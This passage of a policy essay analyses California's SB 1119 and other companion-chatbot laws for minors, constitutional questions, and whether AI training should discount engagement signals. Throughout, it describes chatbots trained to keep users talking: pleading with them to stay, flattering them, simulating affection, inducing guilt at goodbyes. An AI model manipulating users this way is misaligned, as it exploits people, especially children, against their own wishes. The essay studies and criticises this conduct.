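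None of these limits mentions training, although a company can train a chatbot to hold a user's attention. Legislators twice considered a direct rule on training. AB 1064 originally restricted the use of children's personal information to train AI, and its author wanted companies to obtain consent first. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025) records that amendments of 5 September 2025 removed the restriction. Industry groups had argued that developers collect public web pages in bulk and cannot check each one for a child's data. This objection is fair for web pages but much weaker for conversations on a company's own app, where the company has an account and often an age for each user.

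In 2026 the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked legislators to amend SB 1119 to ban unpredictable rewards and training on children's conversations. The enacted law does not explicitly ban either.

The law lets an operator use a minor's personal information from the chatbot only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the minor requested, to protect safety and security, or to meet legal obligations. On the most natural reading, this forbids a company from training its next model on data about which replies kept teenagers talking, as Chai did with its users. The teenager asked for a conversation, and the company can provide one without using it to make later conversations longer.

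A company could reply that improving the model is part of "maintaining" the service, a term that could be read broadly. It could also remove everything that links the conversations to individuals and argue that they are no longer personal information. Both positions are arguable, and a court or prosecutor may have to decide. Training a model to recognise suicidal messages is easier to defend because it protects users' safety.

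Even on the strict reading, the limit covers only whose data a company uses, so a company could train a chatbot for engagement on adults' conversations and offer it to minors, subject to the bans on particular behaviour. The enacted law also omits a safeguard from the June draft, which would have had operators delete minors' conversations within 48 hours by default, leaving little time to collect them for training. Under the enacted law, operators can keep the conversations but may use them only for purposes the law allows.

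### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess its risks to minors and take measures that reasonably reduce them. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. Unlike the ICO's list of harms, California's does not include loss of time.

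An independent auditor must check compliance every two years, but the first audit is not due until 1 January 2029 or a chatbot's public launch, whichever is later. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most companies that make only companion apps. The law has two versions of the audit section, and a separate bill on auditors, AB 1405, determines which applies, but the dates and exemption are the same in both. The public will see only a high-level summary. Auditors must examine how a company complies with the limits on data, so they may be the first outsiders to learn whether it trains on minors' chats.

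Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent failure that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Children and parents can also sue, but only over the crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, notices and barred behaviour, which leaves out training on a child's data. They can sue only for actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so a few lost hours of sleep would not qualify.

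### Six months without the old protections

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors. This responds to a complaint from TechNet, a technology trade association, that operators would have faced two overlapping sets of rules. But the bill sets no date for the deletion, and California laws without a set date normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. The new default settings, notices and bans on certain behaviour begin only on 1 July 2027.

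From January to June 2027, California will have no chatbot-specific requirement that operators remind minors to take a break, tell every user they know is a minor that the chatbot is AI, or keep chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Operators must still disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it is human, maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Consumer protection and criminal law will also continue to apply.

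The gap looks accidental. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) describes another Padilla bill, which would have kept the three duties and made the rule on sexual material stricter. The Assembly moved that bill to the inactive file on 30 August 2026, a day before the Senate accepted the final version of SB 1119. Companies may well keep their existing reminders during the six-month gap, since removing them would save little and look bad. The legislature could also pass an urgent correction. Unless it does, a parent whose child chats for five hours without a reminder in March 2027 will have no claim under the provision that required reminders in December 2026.

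### Is this too much law or too little?

Supporters of SB 1119 argue that chatbots learn to affirm users because affirmation earns good feedback, and that default settings relieve parents who cannot keep up with every new control. The second argument is strong because default settings protect children even when their parents do nothing, while evidence on social media suggests that tools parents must turn on protect few children.

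Some supporters wanted broader protections. A teachers' union asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate affection or friendship with children. Adam's Law bans romance and claims of a special relationship but does not forbid a chatbot from acting as a friend. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the protections to cover all users.

TechNet objected that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it worked. This was true, but a reminder every three hours was unlikely to do much about attachment, so legislators would have learned little by waiting for the results. TechNet's stronger objection was that a two-hour cap might suit an app designed for companionship, but not a general assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. The law excludes chatbots that colleges provide only for education, but has no similar exception for high schools, and a student writing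 a long essay could reach the limit by early evening. A cap on companionship alone would be fairer, though operators would then have to decide minute by minute whether a student discussing *Romeo and Juliet* was doing schoolwork or seeking companionship.

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that the ban on discouraging breaks does not distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, well-meant conversation. For example, a tutor might reasonably tell a child to finish the last sum before stopping. Since the law requires only reasonable measures, a prosecutor who brought a case over that remark would probably lose. Flattery will be harder to judge, because people disagree about how much praise a child's poem deserves.

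### New York, other states, Congress and China

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) notes that New York regulated companion chatbots before California did. New York's law covers users of all ages and requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind people at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

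New York's law comes closer to addressing the problem of engagement in its definition of a companion than in the duties it places on operators. It defines a companion as a system that remembers users' preferences to personalise conversations and "facilitate ongoing engagement", asks unprompted questions about emotions, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. An operator may do all three as long as it has the protocol and sends the reminders. New York legislators went further in 2026 by passing S. 9051, a bill that builds on the vetoed AB 1064. Two Californian children's groups urged their own legislators to copy parts of the New York bill.

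Washington and Oregon passed laws in 2026 that deal more directly with chatbots that pressure users to stay. Washington's HB 2225 bars manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including simulating loneliness or guilt when the minor wants to leave. Oregon's SB 1546 has a similar ban and also restricts unpredictable rewards designed to increase engagement, an idea California dropped in 2025.

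In Congress, the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companion chatbots for minors. Legislators would not have to decide how much attachment is too much, but the ban would have the same drawback for minors as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat. The SAFE Bots Act, a House bill from December 2025, is much less restrictive. It would require advice to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and would override state laws on the same matters. If it passed in that form, a three-hour reminder could replace California's one-hour limit.

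In December 2025, President Trump also signed an executive order to restrain state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and called for a federal law to pre-empt them. The order told officials not to propose pre-empting state child safety laws, but that exception does not expressly stop the task force from suing over a chatbot law.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that prohibited providers of human-like AI services from designing them to replace social contact or induce dependence. Providers also had to let users leave easily and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. These provisions applied to adults as well as minors, but minors also needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services.

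| Law, bill or draft | Dependence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New York law (2025) | No direct limit | Reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| Adam's Law (California) | Bans on romance, claims of emotion and encouraging reliance, for minors | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits |
| HB 2225 (Washington) | Ban on manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional relationship | No cap |
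| SB 1546 (Oregon) | Limits on unpredictable rewards and guilt-inducing goodbyes, for minors | No cap |
| GUARD Act (federal bill) | No companion chatbots for minors | No cap needed |
| SAFE Bots Act (federal bill) | No direct limit | Advice to take a break after three hours |
| Chinese draft (2025) | Dependence may not be a design goal, at any age | Reminder after two hours |

The Chinese draft comes closest to regulating what a company optimises for, but it would also be the hardest of these to check from outside, because a company can encourage dependence without recording it as a goal. California's list is easier to check, but it allows a company to train for engagement as long as its chatbot avoids the listed behaviour.

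### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

In the United States, the validity of these laws may depend on whether a chatbot's words count as speech under the First Amendment. The first significant ruling was Judge Conway's in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model should qualify, but she let the company raise its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court has reviewed her reasoning, and a company with better arguments could get a different ruling.

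The Assembly's privacy committee relies on several scholars in arguing that the state has broad latitude to act. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in *Moody* that the link between a person's right to speak and a system's output may weaken as the system makes more decisions on its own. The law professor Cass Sunstein argues that AI has no more First Amendment rights than a toaster, but that restricting AI speech can still violate people's rights. Eugene Volokh and colleagues point out that when people carefully shape a model to reflect their own views, its output may express their ideas.

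That last point creates a difficulty for the new laws, because complying with Adam's Law will require developers to decide in detail how a chatbot should comfort, praise and say goodbye to a fifteen-year-old. The more carefully they do this, the more the replies resemble something the company chose to say. A company that trained its chatbot simply to keep users talking would have a weaker constitutional claim, because the replies would be more like the personalised feeds that Judge Davila described as a mirror of their users. Obeying the law could therefore strengthen a company's constitutional challenge to it.

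If chatbot output is not speech, and users' right to receive it adds no protection, California needs only a rational basis for all of these rules. If it is speech, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the bans on flattering children and claiming to have feelings, because identifying a violation requires reading what the chatbot wrote, which makes the bans content-based. The time limits apply regardless of topic, so they would more likely face intermediate scrutiny. So would the limit on memory, although a company could argue that choosing what to remember about a listener is part of speaking to them. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction over SB 976 when it struck down the rule on like counts and upheld the default that kept minors' accounts private.

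Bans on the content of a chatbot's messages are therefore generally more open to legal challenge, but some are safer than others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that states may ban misleading commercial speech and can usually require factual disclosures. A chatbot's claim to be human is a false statement to a customer. Asking a child to buy a gift to save the relationship is a sales pitch, which has less protection than other speech. Flattery is harder to ban on these grounds because calling a child's poem brilliant is an opinion.

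The flattery clause may also be too vague. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code was invalid on its face as a content-based law, but it found vagueness problems in rules that depended on whether something was detrimental to a child. The Senate committee thought SB 1119's advertising limits avoided vagueness because they were clear prohibitions. The ban on claiming to be human is also a clear prohibition, but the flattery clause's standard, "disproportionate to the context", is hardly clear.

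The time limits have a different weakness in that they restrict far more conversation than the bans do, including conversations that no one considers harmful, and a teenager without a linked parent cannot lift them. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court criticised a parental consent rule that imposed the state's judgement unless parents overrode it. California would answer that a teenager can still find the same information in a book, through a search engine or from another company's chatbot. That argument helps the state in court, but in making it the state also concedes that the limits will not stop a determined teenager from talking to chatbots all evening.

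## Do rules made for children support discounting engagement for everyone?

Adam's Law limits a 17-year-old to two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots unless a parent agrees to more, and the limit ends at 18. One explanation for rules like this is that the law sets aside children's choices because children, unlike adults, cannot yet choose well for themselves, which confirms that adults' choices should stand. Another is that the law restricts products that exploit weaknesses people have at every age, and legislators start with children because the case is easiest to make for them. Children's law is a precedent for discounting adults' engagement signals only if the second explanation is at least partly right.

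### What does a lack of capacity justify?

John Stuart Mill gave the classic statement of the capacity reading in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may compel a person only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". He restricted this principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children, who need protection from their own actions. On this view, the state may switch off a twelve-year-old's personalised feed for the child's own good, but it may not do the same to a forty-year-old for theirs.

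Mill also had a version of revealed preference. He wrote that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable to them, "or at the least endurable". An operator that treats two hours of viewing as enthusiasm infers much more from a choice than Mill did.

Mill's discussion of alcohol is less favourable to operators than his general principle suggests. He thought alcohol sellers' financial interest in promoting excessive drinking was "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them. But he rejected limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because he thought this treated working people like children. By analogy, a state could restrict the seller by stopping a company from timing notifications to draw adults back, but it could not limit adults' own use to two hours a day.

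Mill extended his exception for children to whole societies that he considered backward, and concluded that despotism was a legitimate way to govern them. A regulator who defended limits on adults by claiming that apps make everyone childish would invite a similar abuse of the idea that some people are unfit to decide for themselves.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a different reason for restricting children in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) explains that Feinberg thought children hold some adult rights in trust. They cannot use these rights yet, but other people can violate them in advance. For example, cutting off a two-month-old's legs would violate its future right to walk down the street. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) adds that Feinberg's trustee protects these rights partly against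 the children themselves. A law could therefore stop a thirteen-year-old from doing something because it would close off choices they would have as an adult. This reason for restricting children does not support restricting adults, because its purpose is to protect adult choice.

Millum argues that Feinberg's examples prove less than people suppose. Cutting off a baby's legs is wrong because it injures the baby now, and it destroys a capacity, not just a few options. Millum also argues that a child's future autonomy gives no one a reason to act today, because respecting autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu a pen today, it does not matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. Millum finds it more plausible that children have a right to a reasonable range of skills and options, but we would then need another moral argument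 to determine which ones.

This criticism limits which online rules Feinberg's idea can support. Protecting a child's sleep, or their growing ability to log off, is close to protecting a capacity. A ban on personalised feeds is harder to defend on that basis, because a teenager who never discovers competitive bridge building as a result has also lost an option.

### Do the laws target children or designs?

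If children's incapacity were the only reason for these laws, protection would shrink as children matured and end when they became adults. Laws motivated by product design would restrict particular features, and some version of those restrictions would also apply to adults.

COPPA fits the capacity reading best. It determines who may consent for a young child, does not regulate how the product works, and stops applying at 13. The age limits in Adam's Law and California's feed laws also fit, as does the fact that the memory rules ease at 16.

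The European and British rules are harder to explain by children's limited capacity to choose alone. The ICO derived its limits on reward loops and data-driven autoplay from the GDPR's fairness principle, which covers everyone's personal data. A regulator could therefore argue that a feature is unfair to an adult if it uses their data to make leaving difficult. That argument would need evidence about adults, because the ICO relied on recitals about children and medical advice about young people's screen use.

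Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) apply the design reading to users in general. In *Digital Fairness Act*, they argue that manipulative and addictive designs can undermine users' autonomy and follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement. The EU's list of features to keep away from minors is consistent with this argument, since endless scrolling and fake notifications also work on adults.

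In paragraph 11 of its guidelines, the European Commission encourages platforms to adopt its measures for all users. This is the most explicit support for the design reading in any of the rules for minors, but it is only encouragement in a non-binding document. The Commission's reason is that a safer service for everyone will be safer for minors. An operator could rank adults' feeds by their stated preferences just to protect minors, without accepting that adults' clicks are misleading.

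California extends its chatbot rules to adults less directly. An operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If it chooses the latter, nobody may change the default settings until the operator has "actual knowledge the user is not a child", according to the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces. This exception covers only the settings. Read literally, the law still requires such an operator to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from excessively flattering adults or simulating romance with them, and to apply the limits on using children's personal information to everyone's conversations. Those limits could keep adults' chats out of engagement training too.

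But an operator can avoid all this by determining its users' ages. California therefore protects adults only when the operator has not determined their ages, and it has not found that adults need the protection. The British data protection duty of 2025 gives no more support for discounting engagement for everyone, because Parliament stated that the duty implies nothing about users who are not children.

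No single rationale explains every children's online protection law. Time caps and account bans make most sense if children lack the capacity to decide for themselves, because they apply however good or bad the product is. The case for restricting autoplay, timed notifications and ranking by watch time depends much more on how the product works. These restrictions are therefore a better starting point than the caps for a precedent that covers adults.

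### When is a choice poor evidence of what someone wants?

The design reading needs a test for when an adult's choice can mislead. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose one that relies closely on what people choose. They start with the rule that option X is better for a person than option Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. When a person's choices conflict, this rule leaves the options unranked. They show that any standard that ranks more options must overrule some of the person's choices.

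Bernheim and Rangel distinguish a person's options from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the timing, the default or the presentation of the options. Suppose a 35-year-old woman decides at breakfast to stop talking to her chatbot at ten that night. At ten, the chatbot says it has one more thing to tell her, and she stays. She had the same two options both times, but she chose differently because the conditions had changed. Because her choices conflict, the strict rule doesn't rank either option as better for her.

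Her choices alone don't show that the breakfast decision is the one that should count. She may judge best in the morning, away from temptation, or at ten, when she can feel how much she is enjoying the conversation. Asking her which decision should count doesn't help, because she would have to answer in advance, as far from the experience as she was at breakfast. This uncertainty is a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which assumes that the reflective self is right.

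Bernheim and Rangel would resolve the conflict with evidence that she misunderstood one of the two situations. People may overlook an option, remember badly, mispredict the consequences or learn too slowly from experience. In one of their examples, someone picks one option after hearing a spoken description and another after getting part of the description in writing. If the room was dark, making the text hard to read, the first choice is the better guide. They apply the same reasoning to addiction, citing neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when a person encounters cues associated with the drug. Choices made away from those cues are therefore better evidence, they argue.

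The woman's decision to stay with the chatbot would be suspect if, for example, she thinks she has stayed for ten minutes when she has stayed for fifty, or if she expected important news and got small talk. But if she knows how long she has stayed and gets roughly what she expected, her decision counts, even if her doctor disapproves.

The test depends on the situation rather than the person's age, so it supports the design reading. Capacity can still matter. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that nearly all decisions by some people, including those with dementia and perhaps young children, may be suspect. An analyst could then substitute the choices of similar people who decide more reliably. This is plausible for a four-year-old using a video app but much less so for a seventeen-year-old, whom most of these laws treat nearly the same way.

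### What are the objections to including adults?

A regulator can misjudge which choices are mistaken. Bernheim and Rangel would settle disagreements with evidence on how people process information, but regulators rarely have much of it, as the ICO's rule on autoplay shows. An error that affects every adult would also do more harm than one that affects only children.

People can value what they use heavily. Someone who rarely leaves home may talk to a companion chatbot for four hours a day and be right that this is the best part of the day. A rule that treated four hours as a sign of harm would get this case wrong. Bernheim and Rangel's rule protects this person if they choose the chatbot in the morning and at night, with and without reminders, because none of those choices conflict.

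Some fifteen-year-olds manage their time better than their parents do, which counts against both a uniform cap for teenagers and a complete exemption for adults. If the concern is that people find it hard to stop, asking them whether they stayed longer than they meant to is more informative than asking their age.

Age assurance burdens everyone, since operators cannot tell who is a minor without learning something about adults too. It also misclassifies some people. Suppose an app has 900 adult users and 100 minors, and its age check is right 95% of the time for both groups. The app will correctly identify 95 minors and wrongly treat 45 adults as minors, so nearly a third of the people under its restrictions will be adults.

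A rule for all users needs no age check. This is a good argument for universal rules that inconvenience adults only slightly, such as switching autoplay off by default. It doesn't justify a universal two-hour cap, because losing the third hour of a conversation they want would be worse for many adults than an age check.

### From legal rules to training decisions

Each of the four legal operations on a signal corresponds to a decision that a chatbot developer makes anyway.

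| Legal operation | Developer's decision | Example from children's law | Possible version for all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on collection | What to log | COPPA: no personal data without a parent's consent | Keep no record of which replies prolonged a chat |
| Bar on use | What to reward | EU guidelines: stated wishes take priority over clicks | Keep the record, but leave it out of the reward model |
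| Removal of a feature | What to ship | AB 1709: no autoplay | No pleas to stay and no unprompted messages |
| Cap | When to stop a session | Adam's Law: two hours a day | Stop at a time the user has set |

For adults, logging engagement but excluding it from the reward is generally better than not logging it. A developer needs logs to notice that a new version has doubled the length of late-night conversations. It can then treat the increase as a warning and ask users whether they are glad they stayed. The risk is that a company will find other uses for the logs. For instance, Meta's use of engagement signals to select training examples would break a strict ban on their use.

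The cap changes most when it moves from children to adults. Users who set their own limit are giving the chatbot an instruction, but a company or legislature that sets one for competent adults is imposing the kind of restriction that Mill opposed placing on drinkers.

### Should AI training aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a broader assumption, that an AI system serves people well when it satisfies their preferences. They call this view preferentist. Their argument begins with how developers infer preferences from choices. A common model makes the probability of a choice proportional to

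e^(β × expected value of the choice)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they almost always choose what is best for them. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula that developers use to train reward models on comparisons.

The model allows only for random mistakes. Suppose 73% of users answer when a chatbot pleads with them to stay, and 27% leave. With β = 1, the model's estimate is that answering is worth one point more to users than leaving. It cannot represent a tactic that reliably gets answers from people who would rather leave.

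A developer could add known biases to the model, but this helps only with those biases. Learning biases from the data is harder because the same behaviour fits both a theory in which people choose what they want and one in which they consistently choose the opposite. Preferring the simpler theory does not rule out the absurd one, so the developer needs something besides behaviour to decide between them.

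Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a system could aim at informed preferences, or what the user would want with more knowledge and reflection, but they consider this a partial solution. If months with a flattering AI companion have changed what someone wants from a friend, more information may not restore the earlier preference, and it is unclear which of the two should count. A system that serves whatever the user currently wants may also shape those wants.

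Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train a general assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and lets the user's values develop without manipulating them. It can put those values ahead of an immediate request. It still learns each user's preferences, but these do not determine what counts as good assistance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept ordinary preference learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip.

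They also argue that developers already do something like this. Paid annotators who compare replies for helpfulness or truthfulness judge them against a standard, rather than by what they would personally enjoy. But Meta's annotators also applied a standard, which was engagement. Replacing preferences with a standard helps only if the standard is good. California's list of things a chatbot may not do to a child is a partial standard of this kind, and a developer could apply much of it to adults, including the rule against discouraging breaks.

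### The case for training on preferences

Defenders of preference-based training can best make their case by conceding that engagement is poor evidence of what users prefer, while keeping those preferences as the goal. If it is bad for a chatbot to trick someone into staying, that is largely because the person wanted to leave. Since this objection depends on what the user wanted, it is a reason to measure preferences better, for instance by using people's instructions or asking them questions the next day.

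Preferences also limit the power of developers. The standards for a good assistant will often be written by the company that sells it. Users who find the assistant preachy can show this through their ratings or by leaving, but a company that trusts its own standard may dismiss their complaints as immaturity. People also want different things from an assistant, and a single standard may suit most people so badly that many would be better served by their own choices.

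Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe, and then criticise, a more formal argument based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about combining people's preferences. Suppose that everyone's preferences, and those of the system acting for them, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's goal must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' goals. This gives a principled reason to aggregate preferences, but it assumes that each person has one consistent set of preferences. The woman who plans to stop at ten and then stays has two sets, and the theorem does not determine which belongs in the sum.

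The defence is convincing as a warning against letting companies decide what is good for their users, but it is weaker where a chatbot has itself changed what a user wants. Neither side has to accept a long session as proof that the user got what they wanted, so a developer can discount engagement without settling whether preferences are the right goal.

### Is discounting engagement an override or a better measurement?

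When the woman answers her chatbot at ten, she is choosing to find out what it has to tell her, not asking the company to make its next model plead more often. If the company leaves her reply out of the reward model, she can still send it and read the answer, so the company has not frustrated her preference. It has only declined to draw a doubtful conclusion from her reply. Discounting engagement in training is therefore usually a decision about how to measure what users want, provided that the developer replaces it with better evidence.

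Discounting engagement becomes an override when better evidence of what the user wants supports the engagement signal and the developer ignores both. Suppose an adult has used an AI companion that begs them to stay, understands what it is doing, and asks several times, when calm, for the begging to continue. A developer who refuses is overriding a considered preference. The refusal may be right, perhaps because the same training would affect other users, but the developer then needs a reason of that kind and cannot claim to be measuring the user's wishes more accurately.

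A regulator who dislikes what people choose can always abuse the language of measurement by claiming that they would want something else if they thought about it properly. Bernheim and Rangel's rule provides some protection, since it does not allow anyone to contradict a choice that a person makes under all the conditions that count as reliable. Letting adults switch the discount off provides more protection. Switching it off at midnight would be weak evidence of what a user wants on reflection, but switching it off at breakfast and leaving it off for a month would be fairly good evidence.

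### Should adults be free to choose a companion chatbot?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a position close to Mill's in September 2025, when he wrote that the company wanted to treat adult users like adults and that an adult who asks for flirtatious conversation should get it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view, but the EFF, which does not sell chatbots, also opposed California's proposed limit on encouraging engagement, especially for adults. Oakland Privacy, by contrast, wanted California's chatbot protections to cover all users.

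Adults can be free to choose a companion even if there are many limits on how the company trains it. An adult who asks for a flirtatious character has given an explicit instruction, but that doesn't mean they want the character to make them feel guilty for going to bed. A rule against making users feel guilty for leaving would still let them have the companion and ask for most kinds of conversation. A ban on romantic chatbots for adults would take away that choice, and the evidence of harm to adults is too mixed to support a ban.

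Some rules already cover adults, mostly through light measures such as New York's reminders and the EU's option of a feed without profiling. The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability also protects some adults, and China's stricter 2025 draft banned designing for dependence for users of all ages.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act is the clearest European attempt to bring addictive design into general consumer law. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 70% of the self-selected respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation wanted binding rules on such designs. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer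 Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope, coherence and ability to protect consumers effectively.

The proposal's ban on loot boxes covers only minors, while the off switch that Stanciuc describes lets the user decide. This fits a mixture of the two readings, in which the Commission treats addictive design as a problem at every age but is more willing to decide for a child.

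A law copied from SB 976 and applied to adults would also need someone other than a parent to lift its restrictions. If an official did this, the state would be supervising how competent people spend their free time. If adults did it themselves, by changing a setting or stating a preference in advance, the law would be relying on their own considered choices.
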